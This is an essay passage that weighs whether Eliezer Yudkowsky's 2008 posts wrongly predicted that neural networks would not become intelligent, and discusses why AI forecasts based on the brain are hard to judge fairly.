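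Neural networks now have a good deal of intelligence, in the sense of broad competence. LeCun and Marcus may still be right that something important is missing. But anyone who concluded in 2008 that networks would never get this far was wrong, and people disagree about whether Yudkowsky had concluded that.

### What the 2008 posts predicted

Pope and Alex Turner think he was. Turner wrote that Yudkowsky had confidently dismissed neural networks, and that their prospects were possibly the most important thing for someone studying intelligence in 2008 to predict correctly. He later edited his comments to say that this was his interpretation of Yudkowsky's posts. Pope wrote that Yudkowsky had explained why he did not expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks, then clarified that Yudkowsky had rejected the brain analogy as a reason to expect it. Pope also thinks that people who were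 optimistic about networks because of the brain were right to be.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he rejected a reason for believing that networks will become intelligent, not the belief itself. A person can hold that belief and still think that most people who share it have bad reasons. This reading fits *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* and *Failure By Analogy* fairly well, since both are mainly about what a resemblance can prove. It also fits another post from 2008, in which Yudkowsky wrote that networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years but that this fact alone did not justify any particular conclusion. He complained there that people kept presenting an old idea as a revolution.

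It fits "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" less well. In that post, which *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* dates to 7 December 2008, someone tells Yudkowsky that neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. He answers that not knowing how your AI works is bad. The defenders point out that he doesn't deny that networks solve problems. But his argument is about what it takes to succeed as well as about safety. He says that it's hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need a concept of lift.

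He then lists five ways people hope to get AI without understanding intelligence. Three are running the most advanced neural network algorithms on powerful computers, waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet, and giving a computer a huge quantity of knowledge. He says the other two, copying a human brain and repeating natural selection, would work with enough time and resources. He groups the neural network method with ideas he plainly thought were foolish, though he doesn't say it would fail.

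*Failure By Affective Analogy*, published in November, goes further and gives the rule that an AI design won't work unless you know it will. Taken literally, this rule implied that the first large language models would fail, because nobody who trained them knew that they would learn to write programs or solve unfamiliar problems.

One defender suggested that Yudkowsky had in mind large networks running a fixed procedure, whereas today's networks learn their procedures through gradient descent. But *Failure By Analogy* mentions networks trained by backpropagation, which conflicts with this defence. Another suggested that he might have expected networks to succeed and kept quiet because he considered them dangerous. Nobody can check that, and accepting it would credit him with a prediction he never made. Yudkowsky's later comments suggest that he was surprised. In 2021 he recalled how he felt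 when GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, and concluded that he must have half forgotten that his earlier claims about what AI could do were only minimums.

So the defenders are right about the two posts on analogy, but Pope and Turner have a good case about the posts on understanding. Yudkowsky suggested that people would have little hope of building AI without a theory of how it worked, though he never said outright that networks could not become intelligent. That suggestion has turned out to be wrong, at least for the abilities networks have now. A reader of the 2012 repost had already objected that machine learning routinely produces working programs that nobody understands.

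This doesn't establish Pope's other claim, that optimism based on the brain was justified. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* he writes that brains and the best AI systems both learn mostly by predicting what they will observe next, with a smaller amount of learning from rewards. He thinks they share this approach because few methods work well. But he also says that the researchers were mostly looking for whatever worked best on language, not trying to copy the brain, and he lists training methods modelled on real neurons among alternatives that mostly did not work very well. If he is right, the optimists had noticed something true about how a successful network would learn, but networks did not succeed by copying the brain more closely.

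### Why the record is hard to score

We hear about Sutskever's reasoning because AlexNet won. Other people must have reasoned from the brain to designs that never worked, but nobody interviews them about it. The failures people remember are mostly the expensive or famous ones, such as the Human Brain Project. So the successes and failures we remember are not a fair sample of predictions based on the brain.

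Many of the predictions were also too vague to be proven wrong. The perceptron's promoters gave no date for automatic translation, so no delay could refute them. Yudkowsky gave no probability that networks would succeed, and "intelligent" can mean anything from naming objects to outperforming every human expert. Forecasts with dates are easier to judge, but a date can be nearly right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, as happened with Moravec's.

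A fair assessment would also compare these forecasts with ones that did not rely on the brain. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who worked on programs that manipulate symbols, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was at least as wrong as the forecasters who relied on the brain. Early forecasters were too optimistic whatever their reasons, so the failures of those who relied on the brain don't show that doing so caused their errors.

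Even when a network succeeds, its resemblance to the brain is only one of several possible causes. LeCun's 1989 network and AlexNet, in 2012, both had a layout inspired by the visual cortex and learned by backpropagation. Between them, computers became thousands of times faster, ImageNet provided more than a million labelled photographs, and researchers found better ways to train deep networks. The resemblance to the brain hardly changed, so it can't explain why the breakthrough came in 2012 rather than 1989. It may still have been necessary, since the extra data and computing power might have achieved much less with a different kind of program. Testing this would have required giving a method without that resemblance the same data, computing power and amount of research.
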